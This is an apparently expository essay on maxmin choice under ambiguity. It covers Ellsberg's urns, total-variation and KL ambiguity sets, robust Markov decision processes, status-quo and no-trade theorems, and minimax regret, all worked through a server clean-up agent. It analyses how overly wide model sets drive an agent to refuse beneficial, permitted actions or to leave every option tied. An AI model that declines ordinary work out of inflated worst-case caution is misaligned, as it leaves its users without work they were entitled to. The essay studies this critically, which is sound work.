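# How wide an agent's set of plausible models should be, and when maxmin choice leads to inaction

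## Maxmin choice and the set of plausible models

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. An agent that follows it keeps a set of probability models it considers plausible. It works out each action's average result under the model least favourable to that action, then takes the action whose worst figure is highest. If the right model is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least the figure it computed. The difficulty is deciding how wide the set should be. A narrow set protects the agent only against small mistakes in its best guess, while a very wide set includes, for almost every action, some model under which that action goes terribly. The agent then refuses, defers to a person, or has no reason to prefer one action to another.

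The maxmin rule grew out of a distinction between risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, and ambiguity, where it is unsure which probabilities are right. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls; the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays 100 dollars. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn. No single probability fits these preferences, because they imply that red and black each have less than an even chance in the other urn, and the two chances have to add up to one. Ellsberg reported that many people keep the preference even when the urn with the known ratio holds only 49 balls of the winning colour. Machina and Siniscalchi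 (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, review the experiments that have since confirmed the basic pattern, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explained the choice this way. A person who knows too little about the second urn to settle on one probability treats a whole set of them as possible, and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. Write $P$ for the set of plausible models (the ambiguity set) and $u(a)$ for the utility of action $a$, which depends on how things turn out. The maxmin value of the action is

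$$V(a) = \min_{p \in P} E_p[u(a)],$$

and the agent picks the action with the highest $V$. If $P$ allows anything from 0 to 100 red balls in the second urn, a bet on either colour there has a maxmin value of 0, against 50 for a bet on the 50–50 urn (counting one unit of utility per dollar). The agent takes the minimum separately for each action, so it judges the bet on red as if the urn held no red balls and the bet on black as if it held no black ones. It need not believe either. Ellsberg made the same point about people who lean towards the worst case: they are conservative, and do not actually expect the worst.

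Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper derived the formula from axioms about preferences, two of which are central. Certainty independence requires that if someone prefers one action to another, mixing both with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change the preference. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good actions be at least as good as either. This is attractive in the urn example because someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. These two axioms and some standard ones hold exactly when the formula, with some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, reproduces the person's preferences. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent to everything.

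But the axioms allow any non-empty set of that shape, from a single prior up to the set of all priors. They support taking a minimum but don't specify which set to take it over. An observer could in principle infer a person's set from their choices, but an agent that somebody builds has to be given one.

### A script on an unfamiliar server

Suppose an agent can run a clean-up script on a server it has not seen before. The outcome is worth +10 if the script works and −100 if it damages the server. The agent's fallback, the action available to it if it does not proceed, is to leave the server alone, which is worth 0. Its nominal model, which is its best single model of the situation, gives damage a probability of 0.02.

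At a damage probability of $p$, running the script is worth

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p.$$

Under the nominal model this comes to 7.8, so an agent that trusts that model runs the script. The value falls to 0 at $p = 1/11$, or about 0.091. A maxmin agent considers only the highest damage probability in its set, because the script does worst there. It runs the script if that probability is below 1/11 and takes the fallback if it is higher. The break-even probability is about four and a half times the nominal one, and a first guess about an unfamiliar machine could plausibly be off by that much.

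### Measuring how wide the set is

To choose a width, a designer needs a measure of the distance between models. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces how the field came to use such measures. Early work often used sets of all distributions with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always contain some that plentiful data would rule out. Later researchers took a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the observed data, and included every distribution within a chosen distance of it, called the radius. At radius 0, the set contains only the reference distribution, and maxmin becomes ordinary expected-value maximisation.

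The simplest distance is total variation: the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. With $\hat p$ for the nominal model,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, \hat p) = \max_{B} \, |p(B) - \hat p(B)|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all events. The server example has only two outcomes, so this is just the difference between the two damage probabilities. The agent switches to the fallback at a radius of $1/11 - 0.02$, about 0.071. Every extra 0.01 of radius takes 1.1 off the worst-case value of running the script.

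With a radius of 0.18, the damage probability can rise to 0.20. The lower bound would be negative, so it is set to zero, and the set is the interval [0, 0.2]. The worst-case value of running the script is then $10 - 22 = -12$. The set also contains models in which the script is safer than the agent thought, but they don't affect the choice.

The other common measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For models with finitely many outcomes it is

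$$\mathrm{KL}(p, \hat p) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)},$$

in units called nats. It is the average amount of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one observation gives for $p$ over $\hat p$ when $p$ is in fact right. The divergence between the break-even model and the nominal one is about 0.069 nats, so this is the KL radius at which the maxmin agent stops running the script. To get a feel for the size: if the damage rate really were 1/11, it would take about 43 runs before the expected evidence against the nominal model reached odds of 20 to 1. An agent can be wrong by enough to reverse its decision and have little chance of noticing from a handful of trials.

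KL divergence is not symmetric, so a KL radius means little unless the order of the two models is stated. Kuhn and colleagues put the nominal model second, as in the formula above, and treat the reverse order as a different kind of ambiguity set. In reverse order, the break-even model is only 0.043 nats from the nominal model. At a radius of 0.05 nats, the agent runs the script if the nominal model comes second (the highest damage probability in the set is about 0.078 and the worst-case value about +1.4) but declines if it comes first (about 0.099 and −0.8).

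The second quirk is that, with the nominal model in second place, the divergence is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an event the nominal model rules out. No KL set of finite radius includes such a model. If the agent had seen a few clean runs and naively set its nominal damage probability to 0, every model in a KL set of any finite radius would also give damage probability 0, and the agent would always run the script. A total variation set of radius 0.18 around the same nominal model would include a model with damage probability 0.18, under which running the script is worth −9.8.

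By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This bound can be loose. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.069 nats, which limits total variation to 0.186, but the actual value is 0.071.

### Two forms of paralysis

Paralysis can mean two things for a maxmin agent. One is inaction, where the agent takes the fallback although acting has the higher expected value under the nominal model. The server agent does this at any total variation radius above 0.071. If the payoff from damage were −1,000 instead of −100, running the script would have an expected value of −10.2 even under the nominal model, so declining would be ordinary prudence, not inaction in this sense. Inaction is not necessarily a mistake. With [0, 0.2] as its set of damage probabilities, the agent gives up an expected gain of 7.8 if the nominal model is right, but avoids an expected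 loss of 12 if the damage probability is really 0.2.

The other form is indifference, in which every action ties at the worst possible value. A second urn from Ellsberg illustrates this. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mix. The agent can bet on red, on black, on red or yellow, or on black or yellow, each for a prize of 100. A maxmin agent who knows that a third of the balls are red values these bets at about 33, 0, 33 and 67. Without that knowledge, the agent can no longer exclude models in which all the balls are one colour. Each bet is certain to lose under at least one of those models, so all four are worth 0 and maxmin cannot rank them.

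The server agent reaches the same point if its set contains one model in which the script is certain to do damage and another in which the server is certain to suffer the same damage if left alone. Running the script and doing nothing then both have a maxmin value of −100. Asking an operator has the same value if some model in the set predicts that it will also end in that damage. In a tie, maxmin does not favour inaction over the other actions, so the agent may do nothing or run the script.

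Indifference also differs from having no ranking. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows how one set of priors can support both maxmin and a stricter standard, on which an agent prefers one action to another only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. With the set [0, 0.2], running the script is better than the fallback below 1/11 and worse above it, so the stricter standard doesn't rank the two, while under maxmin the agent leaves the server alone. Much of maxmin's apparent excess caution comes from turning disagreement among models into a decision for the fallback. Ellsberg thought that considering only the worst case would discard probability judgments supported by evidence. He proposed a weighted average of the worst case and the best estimate, an early example of the graded rules that let an agent be partly cautious.

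### What the fallback costs

So far we have assumed that leaving the server alone has a payoff of 0. Often the payoff is negative, because the disk keeps filling or a person has to drop other work to deal with it. Suppose it is −5. The agent then runs the script as long as $10 - 110p$ is above −5, which holds for $p$ below 15/110, about 0.136. The total variation radius at which it stops running the script rises from 0.071 to 0.116.

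| Highest damage probability in the set | Total variation radius | KL radius (nats) | Worst-case value of running | Choice if fallback is worth 0 | Choice if fallback is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | run | run |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 2.3 | run | run |
| 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0 | tie | run |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.120 | −3.2 | fallback | run |
| 0.136 | 0.116 | 0.153 | −5 | tie | tie |
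| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.298 | −12 | fallback | fallback |

Whether a set is too wide therefore depends on what the agent gives up by not acting, so no single threshold applies in general. Even the set [0, 0.2] does not stop the agent if the fallback loses more than 12. A designer who enters 0 for the fallback is claiming that the agent loses nothing by not acting.

The fallback can also be ambiguous. Suppose the server, if left alone, fails with some unknown probability of up to 0.15, at a loss of 100. The worst-case value of leaving it alone is then −15, so the agent with the set [0, 0.2] runs the script after all, since the script's worst-case value is −12. The extra uncertainty makes this maxmin agent more willing to act. Whether the rule produces inaction therefore depends partly on whether the designer was as cautious in modelling the risks of doing nothing as the risks of acting. Ellsberg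 expected people to be less cautious about doing nothing. Familiar courses of action tend to look like known risks, sometimes only because people overlook what could go wrong with them, and an ambiguity-averse rule will then favour the status quo, perhaps even at high risk.

### Decisions in sequence

Most agents make many decisions, and each one affects the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process: at every step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A policy $\pi$ tells it what to do given what has happened so far, and its return $R(\pi, p)$ is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In a robust Markov decision process the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an ambiguity set, and it looks for the policy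 that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in P} R(\pi, p).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, "Nature", picks the transition probabilities once, before anything happens. The radius can differ between transitions, and can be larger where the agent has fewer observations.

Because the adversary chooses only once, the agent can sometimes learn which model it is facing. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, but an agent with memory can choose at random once, see which state it reached, and reach the good state on every later attempt.

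Learning does not help the server agent in the same way. Suppose it meets a new server of the same kind every day, always with the set [0, 0.2] for the damage probability and a fallback worth 0. If the probability is 0.2, each run has an expected value of −12 regardless of what earlier runs showed, so any policy that ever runs the script has a negative worst-case return. The maxmin policy is therefore never to run it. The agent then gets no observations that could narrow its set, and if the nominal model is right, it gives up an expected 7.8 every day.

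## Proofs that a maxmin agent can be left unable to act

The server agent's refusal to run its script depends on the particular numbers in the example, but economists and computer scientists have proved more general results. Depending on the assumptions, an investor makes no trade at any price within a range, a planner keeps the current policy whatever the evidence, all actions tie, or the probabilities have no effect on the decision. A designer who wants the agent to act has to break one of the assumptions that lead to inaction.

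### A range of prices without trade

Suppose an asset pays 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not. An investor can buy the asset or sell it short, which means receiving the price now and owing the asset's payoff later. The investor believes only that the event's probability lies between $l$ and $h$. If the probability is $q$, buying one unit at price $c$ has an expected value of $q - c$, and selling one unit short has an expected value of $c - q$. The lowest expected values are therefore $l - c$ for buying and $c - h$ for selling short. Staying out is worth 0, so a maxmin investor buys when $c < l$, sells short when $c > h$, and does neither at prices in between.

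The range of prices at which a maxmin investor does not trade is as wide as the interval of probabilities. An investor with a single probability $q$ buys below $q$ and sells above it, so $q$ is the only price at which the investor has nothing to gain from trading. If an asset pays 1 when the clean-up script damages the server, and the set of probabilities is [0, 0.2], a maxmin investor does not trade at any price between 0 and 0.2. An investor who used only the nominal probability of 0.02 would buy below 0.02 and sell above it.

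Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, proved the result for assets in general. Their investor starts with a fixed amount of wealth and has a smooth utility function that is either linear or concave. A concave function represents risk aversion, since each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last. For a very small trade, either function is close to a straight line, so risk aversion hardly matters and the investor decides by worst-case expected profit. At any price inside the range, that profit is negative in both directions, because the investor judges a purchase by the model in which the asset is worth least and a short sale by the model in which it is worth most. A larger trade doesn't help, since concavity makes the losses weigh more heavily. Dow and Werlang (1988), in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice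 of portfolio*, had already shown that the range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

Dow and Werlang's theorem represents beliefs with a capacity, which gives each event a weight but does not require the weights of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, illustrate it with an asset that pays 3 in a good state and 1 in a bad one, where the investor gives the good state a weight of 0.4 and the bad state 0.3. The missing 0.3 is ambiguity, so the probability of the good state could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The asset's expected payoff then runs from 1.8 to 2.4, and the investor does not trade at prices in that range. Chateauneuf and Ventura also showed that the theorem holds whenever the utility function is concave and the weights of an event and its opposite never add up to more than 1,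 which is less than Dow and Werlang had assumed. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, the width of the no-trade range equals the amount by which the two weights fall short of 1.

The investor's inaction depends on the assumption that initial wealth is certain. An investor who already holds the 1-or-0 asset will sell all of it at a price $c$ inside the range, because each unit is worth only $l$ in the worst case, which is less than $c$. The maxmin investor therefore chooses the position without ambiguity, which need not be the status quo. The server agent does nothing only because its designer assigned a known value of 0 to leaving the server alone.

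### Evidence that makes no difference

A maxmin agent can also disregard free evidence. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage imagined a person with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it is worth −1. Using it is worth +1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test always passes a sound ladder and passes a defective one only once in a thousand times. Using the ladder if it passes and replacing it otherwise is worth +1 if the ladder is sound and, on average, −1.009 if it is defective. Replacing it regardless is worth −1 in both cases, so a maxmin agent does that, giving up a gain of 2 if the ladder is sound to avoid an expected loss of 0.009 if it is defective. Savage called this kind of behaviour "absurd on the face of it". The agent would replace the ladder regardless of the result as long as the test had any chance of passing a defective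 one, and would be indifferent between the two policies if it had none.

Savage's example does produce an absurd result, but only with an extreme set, one that includes a model in which the ladder is certainly defective. Narrowing the set very slightly removes the absurdity. If the set caps the probability of a defect at 0.99, following the test is worth about −0.989 in the worst case, which is better than −1, so the agent follows the test.

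Economists met the same problem in treatment choice, where a planner decides whether a new treatment or policy should replace the current one. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, studied the choice for a planner with data from a randomised experiment. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, generalised Manski's finding that a maxmin planner sticks with the status quo. Write $\theta$ for the unknown state of the world, $W(0,\theta)$ for welfare under the current policy and $W(1,\theta)$ for welfare under the new one. The planner commits in advance to a rule that turns each possible set of data into a share of the population, from 0 to 1, that will get the new policy. The theorem needs at least one state in which the new policy is no better than the current one, and it needs

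$$\inf_{\theta} W(0,\theta) \;=\; \inf_{\theta:\, W(1,\theta)\le W(0,\theta)} W(0,\theta).$$

Keeping the current policy regardless of the data is a maxmin solution if that policy's lowest value over all states equals its lowest value over the states in which the new policy is no better.

In any state where the new policy is no improvement, a rule can do no better than leave everyone on the current policy and get $W(0,\theta)$. So no rule has a worst case above the right-hand side of the equation. The rule that always keeps the current policy has the left-hand side as its worst case. The two sides are equal, so no rule has a better worst case.

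If the current policy has a known value of 0, the condition holds automatically. If the new policy also does harm in at least one state, keeping the current policy is the only solution. The data follow a normal distribution, so every range of results has some chance of occurring in every state. A rule that adopts the new policy after some results will therefore sometimes adopt it in a state where it does harm, and the rule's expected value in that state is below 0. Maxmin ranks rules by their lowest expected value across states, so it ranks any such rule below keeping the current policy, however small the chance of the mistake.

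When the condition fails, the agent may act. It fails in the version of the server example where a server left alone may break down, so that leaving it alone has a worst-case value of −15. Running the script is never worth less than −12, so leaving the server alone is also worth at least −12 in any model where running the script is no improvement. The two sides of the equation are −15 and −12, and the agent runs the script.

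Montiel Olea and colleagues mainly study partial identification, where even unlimited data would not settle the question. Manski, who worked on the idea in the 1990s, describes a choice between two treatments where the planner could know every observable fact about the population and still not know which treatment is better on average. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' running example, a planner has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries but none at home. The planner assumes that the effects in any two countries differ by at most a constant $C$ for each unit of difference in their background characteristics. In one version with two other countries, $C$ is 2.5 and the country most similar to home is 7.5 units away, so the home effect can differ from that country's effect by up to 18.75. If both countries had an effect of exactly 10, the home effect could be anywhere from −8.75 to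 28.75.

The status-quo theorem holds even without partial identification, as in Manski's original version. But partial identification makes a weaker standard that might have helped, admissibility, useless. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. When the planner can learn the relevant effect from data, this standard eliminates many foolish rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification it eliminates none, not even a rule that adopts the policy only after bad results. A planner who first used the data to discard states, for instance with confidence regions, would be solving a different problem and could reach a different decision.

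### When every action ties

Maxmin tends to select a fallback whose value is known, but if the fallback can be as bad as anything else, maxmin may fail to single out any action. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) state that every treatment rule is a maxmin solution if one admitted distribution gives treated and untreated people alike the lowest possible outcome with certainty. The argument works for any set of actions. Suppose every action yields the lowest possible outcome, $v$, under one admitted model. Then no action has a maxmin value above $v$, and none can have a value below $v$ because no outcome is worse. All actions, including policies that make good use of data, therefore have a maxmin value of exactly $v$.

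The earlier tie in the server example, which took two models, is easier to break. Suppose damage is worth −100. In the first model, running the script is certain to do damage and leaving the server alone is worth 0. In the second, leaving it alone is certain to do damage and running the script is worth 10. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions gets −50 on average in the first model and −45 in the second, so its worst case is −50, better than the −100 of either action alone. The coin does not help if both actions end in damage in a single model.

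The tie also disappears if the set limits how much weight the disastrous model can have. Suppose the agent puts weight 0.9 on its nominal model and the remaining 0.1 on any model, including one in which the server is lost whatever the agent does. Running the script then has a worst-case value of $0.9 \times 7.8 - 0.1 \times 100$, or about −3, and leaving the server alone has a worst-case value of −10, so the agent runs the script. The disaster lowers the value of both actions by 10, so the choice depends only on their values under the nominal model. A designer can therefore keep hopeless scenarios in the set, as long as the agent cannot give them full weight.

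### When the probabilities drop out

KL sets leave out events that the nominal model rules out, but not events that are merely improbable. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, calculated the radius at which improbable events can take over the decision in a robust Markov decision process. Their set has the nominal model in second place in the divergence, with a separate radius constraint for each state and action. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Once the radius reaches

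$$\ln \frac{1}{p_{\min}},$$

the worst model moves the agent with certainty to the worst next state that the nominal model allows.

To see why, take any reachable next state with nominal probability $p$ and consider the model that gives it probability 1. The KL formula then has only one term, $\ln(1/p)$, which is at most $\ln(1/p_{\min})$. A set with that radius therefore contains such a model for every reachable next state, and the adversary can choose the worst of them. The same happens at every later step. The agent therefore maximises the lowest total reward it could possibly collect, and an outcome with a nominal probability of one in a thousand counts as much as one with a probability of a half.

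In the server example, the smallest positive probability is the 0.02 chance of damage, so the threshold is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats. The agent stops running the script at a radius of 0.069 nats, about 56 times smaller. At 1 nat, the highest damage probability in the set is already about 0.43, and running the script has a worst-case value of about −37. The threshold is therefore the radius at which the nominal probabilities stop mattering at all, and a radius below it does not guarantee that the agent will act.

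The problem is worse for long tasks, because a separate constraint for each state and action lets the adversary choose the worst allowed model at every step. If a job consists of ten commands, each with a nominal damage probability of 0.02, the nominal chance that at least one does damage is about 18 per cent. At a radius of 0.069 nats per command, the highest damage probability allowed for each command is 1/11, and the chance that at least one does damage rises to 61 per cent.

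Past the threshold, the agent can still prefer one action to another. If one action's worst reachable result is −5 and another's is −100, it takes the first. It is indifferent only if every action has some chance, however slight, of reaching the same worst state, in which case a large enough radius makes all the actions equal in value. Models of complex environments often give small positive probabilities to many transitions, which raises the threshold but also lets more actions reach the worst state.

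### Minimising regret instead

Savage's own remedy was to compare each action with the best action under the same model. The difference is the action's regret, and a minimax-regret agent picks the action whose largest regret over the set of models is smallest.

Over the set [0, 0.2], running the script has its greatest regret at a damage probability of 0.2, where it is worth −12 and leaving the server alone is worth 0. The regret is 12. Leaving the server alone has its greatest regret at a damage probability of 0, where the agent misses a gain of 10. An agent that must choose one action outright therefore still refuses, though narrowly. If it can randomise and runs the script with probability $a$, its regret is $12a$ at one end of the set and $10(1-a)$ at the other. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

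$$12a = 10(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{10}{22} \approx 0.45.$$

The maximum regret is then about 5.5. A maxmin agent gains nothing from randomising here, because any chance of running the script brings its worst case below 0.

Widening the set makes a minimax-regret agent less likely to run the script, but the probability never reaches zero. If the set is $[0, h]$ with $h$ above 1/11, the agent runs the script with probability $1/(11h)$. This is 0.76 when the highest damage probability is 0.12, and 0.09 when the set contains every probability from 0 to 1. An agent that meets many such servers would therefore sometimes run the script and collect observations, which the maxmin agent never does. However, it gives up the maxmin agent's guarantee against an average loss. With $h = 0.2$, it runs the script with probability 10/22, and if the damage probability is 0.2, it loses about 5.5 on average, while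 the maxmin agent loses nothing.

Minimizing maximum regret can also make evidence worth buying when a maxmin agent would ignore it. In another of Savage's examples, there are three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A person has to guess the denomination of the odd coin, pays 8 for a wrong guess, and may inspect one coin for a fee of 1. Regardless of what the person does, there is also a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The tax and bonus don't affect regret, and the solution is to inspect a coin at random and guess the opposite denomination, for an expected loss of 3⅔, compared with 4 for guessing by coin toss without looking. A maxmin agent guesses "penny" without looking, because it is poorest when it has to pay the tax and only wants to avoid paying more in that case.

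Savage thought minimax regret was wrong for some decisions. An agent following the rule tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept an even-money bet, whatever the bet is about. His example was a bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, and he expected readers to regard the other side as a very sound investment. He found the rule acceptable mainly when the greatest regret is small, which cheap observations often make possible.

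Another oddity of the rule is that options the agent never uses can change its choice. Suppose the agent could also run a faster script, worth 15 if it works and −200 if it does damage. At a damage probability of 0, the best available result is now 15, so the greatest regret for leaving the server alone rises from 10 to 15. The greatest regret for running the original script stays at 12. An agent that cannot randomise therefore switches from refusing to running the original script. An agent that can randomise runs the original script with probability 15/22 instead of 10/22 and never runs the faster one. Maxmin values do not depend on the other options in this way.

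Critics have asked whether minimax regret also ignores evidence. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler 2015) recounts how Giovanni Parmigiani showed in 1992 that there are relevant experiments for which a minimax-regret agent would never pay anything. Sadler replies that minimax regret still differs from maxmin, because in some problems no experiment has any value to a maxmin agent, whereas one can always devise an experiment for which a minimax-regret agent would pay. Agents who maximise expected utility also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. But whether minimax regret makes use of evidence depends on what the agent wants. Guggenberger and colleagues studied planners who care about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, rather than the average. For these planners, when the sample includes both treated and untreated people, every treatment rule has the same maximum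 regret, so minimax regret gives no reason to choose one over another.

The planner who extrapolates from other countries faces a different difficulty with minimax regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if the effect remains uncertain enough relative to the sampling error, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. Some of these rules use only one weighted average of the estimates and give the policy to a larger share of people as that average rises. All rules of this kind randomise after some results. In the version with $C$ at 2.5, one solution gives the new policy to everyone once the estimate from the most similar country reaches 18.75. Another solution, with the same greatest regret, gives it to only about 92 per cent of the population when that estimate is 20. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the solution that randomises least often.

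Randomising is easier to accept when it means dividing a population. Manski showed that minimax-regret rules generally split people between treatments, which spreads the risk and can reveal which treatment works better. An operator with 22 similar servers could run the script on 10 of them for the same reason. With a single irreplaceable server, the same fraction becomes the probability of running the script, so the operator would be gambling with the whole server.

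### Keeping several policies ready

If the unknown probabilities stay fixed, an agent can prepare for several possibilities and find out later which one is true. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) compute a small set of policies in advance so that at least one has low regret under each plausible model. In their illustration, an actuator slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and a calibration setting works better the closer it is to that amount. The best single setting, 1/2, has a maximum regret of 1/4. Choosing among the settings 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and choosing among five evenly spaced settings reduces it to 1/64.

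These figures are for an agent that ends up with the best policy in the portfolio, and they leave out the effort of finding it. Engelen and colleagues measured that effort separately, with an algorithm that keeps trying whichever policy could still plausibly be the best. In a simulated data centre, where returns could reach 2,080, a portfolio of ten policies reduced the greatest regret in their samples from 14.28 to 0.80. After 10,000 trials, the algorithm identified the best of the ten in only about half of its runs, though the policy it recommended was usually almost as good. They also prove that finding or checking a portfolio is computationally hard in general, so their practical method relies on approximations.

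By this measure, a portfolio of "run the script" and "leave it alone" would have no regret in the server example. But the agent has to run the script to find out which policy is right, and it may lose a server each time. The approach is much better suited to a data centre's cooling system, where a poor choice wastes some energy and the agent can try again, than to a decision the agent cannot undo.

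### Is the rule itself at fault?

Some defenders of expected utility reject maxmin however wide the set of models is. One complaint is that it provides less caution than it seems to. Maxmin guards against bad models, but within the worst model the agent still judges a gamble by its expected value. If the server agent knows that the damage probability is exactly 0.09, it runs the script for an expected gain of 0.1 and accepts a 9 per cent chance of losing 100. If it knows only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.092, it refuses, although the danger may well be smaller. Defenders of maxmin have to concede this, because the maxmin guarantee covers expected values. An agent that should avoid large losses even at known odds needs a utility function that penalises them.

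The critics' conclusion that all caution belongs in the utility function doesn't follow from the proofs. In Ellsberg's two-urn example, a bet on either urn pays the same prize or nothing, so no utility function for money can explain why people prefer the urn with known odds. Risk aversion also can't reproduce the no-trade range, because an investor with a single probability and a smooth utility function stays out at only one price. Critics can reply that a rational investor should not have such a range, but that is a disagreement about what rational caution is, and the proofs do not resolve it.

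A harder objection concerns the line between risk and ambiguity. Either the script will damage this particular server or it won't, and a sufficiently well-informed observer could say which. If the agent therefore accepts both 0 and 1 as possible "correct" probabilities of damage, running the script has a worst-case value of −100, and no reward for success, however large, would persuade it to go ahead, even though its evidence hasn't changed. The best reply in defence of maxmin is that the set should contain the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports, not the ones that perfect knowledge would supply. This is reasonable, but the maxmin axioms don't require it, so the designer has to add the restriction separately.

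Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, show that ignoring an observation is sometimes correct. This gives defenders of maxmin a better answer to another criticism, that the agent stays defensive forever, however favourable its experience. In their example, an agent must predict whether a quantity is 0 or 1. It knows that 1 has a probability of 2/3, and it is about to observe a signal whose connection with the quantity is entirely unknown. If it always predicts 1, it errs a third of the time under every model. If it instead updates every model on the signal, the probability of 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so it tosses a coin and errs half the time.

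Grünwald and Halpern attribute the difference to when an imaginary adversary picks the model. The agent should update on the signal if the adversary picks after it arrives, but in this example should ignore it if the adversary picks before. They acknowledge that most agents face no adversary, so the analysis supports ignoring evidence only in problems with this structure.

Updating each model separately would not help the server agent, because each model's damage rate is fixed and clean runs do not change it. The agent has to drop models that fit the record badly. For example, 32 clean runs in a row are less than a twentieth as likely at the break-even rate of 1/11 as at a rate of 0. An agent that then dropped the models with rates of 1/11 or more would start running the script, but someone else, such as a human mentor, would have to make those 32 runs first.

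A Bayesian agent has to fill the same gap in the evidence with a prior, and its decision can depend heavily on the prior it picks. If it spreads its belief evenly over damage probabilities from 0 to 0.2, the average is 0.1, running the script has an expected value of −1, and the Bayesian leaves the server alone too. The two agents differ when enough servers are still to come. Knowing the true damage rate would raise the Bayesian's expected result from 0 to about 2.3 per server, so it will accept some losses on early runs in order to learn. The maxmin agent places no value on the same knowledge, because at a rate of 0.2 an informed agent would also leave every server alone.

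## Statistical methods for sizing the set from data

Although the server agent never runs its script, it may have a record of runs by human operators. Suppose they ran it 50 times on similar servers and one run did damage. The observed damage rate is 0.02, which the agent uses as its nominal probability. A designer could then include every damage probability that fits the record at some level of confidence, or every one that a statistical test would often fail to distinguish from 0.02. The designer could instead pick the radius whose decisions perform best. These methods can disagree about whether the agent should act, because their estimates of the highest plausible damage probability range from 0.06 to 0.21, and the agent won't run the script once that probability reaches 0.091.

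### Confidence regions

The usual method is to make the ambiguity set a confidence region, which contains the true model with a chosen probability $1-\delta$. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard region for a robust Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two models' probabilities and so equals twice the total variation. If the data contain $n$ observed transitions for each pair of a state and an action, the radius around the observed frequencies is

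$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{S A\, 2^S}{\delta}}.$$

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. If the L1 distance is above $\psi$, the observed frequency of some group of next states exceeds its true probability by more than $\psi/2$. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to $\exp(-n\psi^2/2)$. There are fewer than $2^S$ groups for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs, so the chance that it happens for at least one group and pair is at most $SA\,2^S \exp(-n\psi^2/2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\psi$ gives the radius.

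With 20 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 0.65 at 100 observations per pair and 2.06 at 10. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so with 10 observations the set excludes no distribution. Every action then leads to the worst state under some model in the set, and the actions differ only in their immediate rewards. The designer would need about 2,100 observations per pair, or roughly 170,000 in all, to bring the radius down to 0.142, the L1 equivalent of the server agent's break-even radius.

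Most of this requirement comes from the $2^S$ term, which contributes 13.9 of the logarithm's value of 21.2. Petrik and Russell show that a designer who knows in advance how the states rank from best to worst can replace $2^S$ with $S$. A designer might know such a ranking in an inventory problem where more stock is never worse than less. The radius at 10 observations then falls to 1.44, which is small enough to exclude some models.

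The server example has one decision and two outcomes, so the expression inside the logarithm reduces to $2/\delta$. After 50 runs, the region still allows damage probabilities up to 0.212, and running the script has a worst-case value of about −13. If the observed rate stayed at 0.02, the agent would need 367 recorded runs before it ran the script itself. Much of this caution comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any damage rate and so is loose for rates near zero. An exact one-sided binomial bound on the same 50 runs is 0.0914, almost exactly the break-even probability.

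### Sets that need not contain the true model

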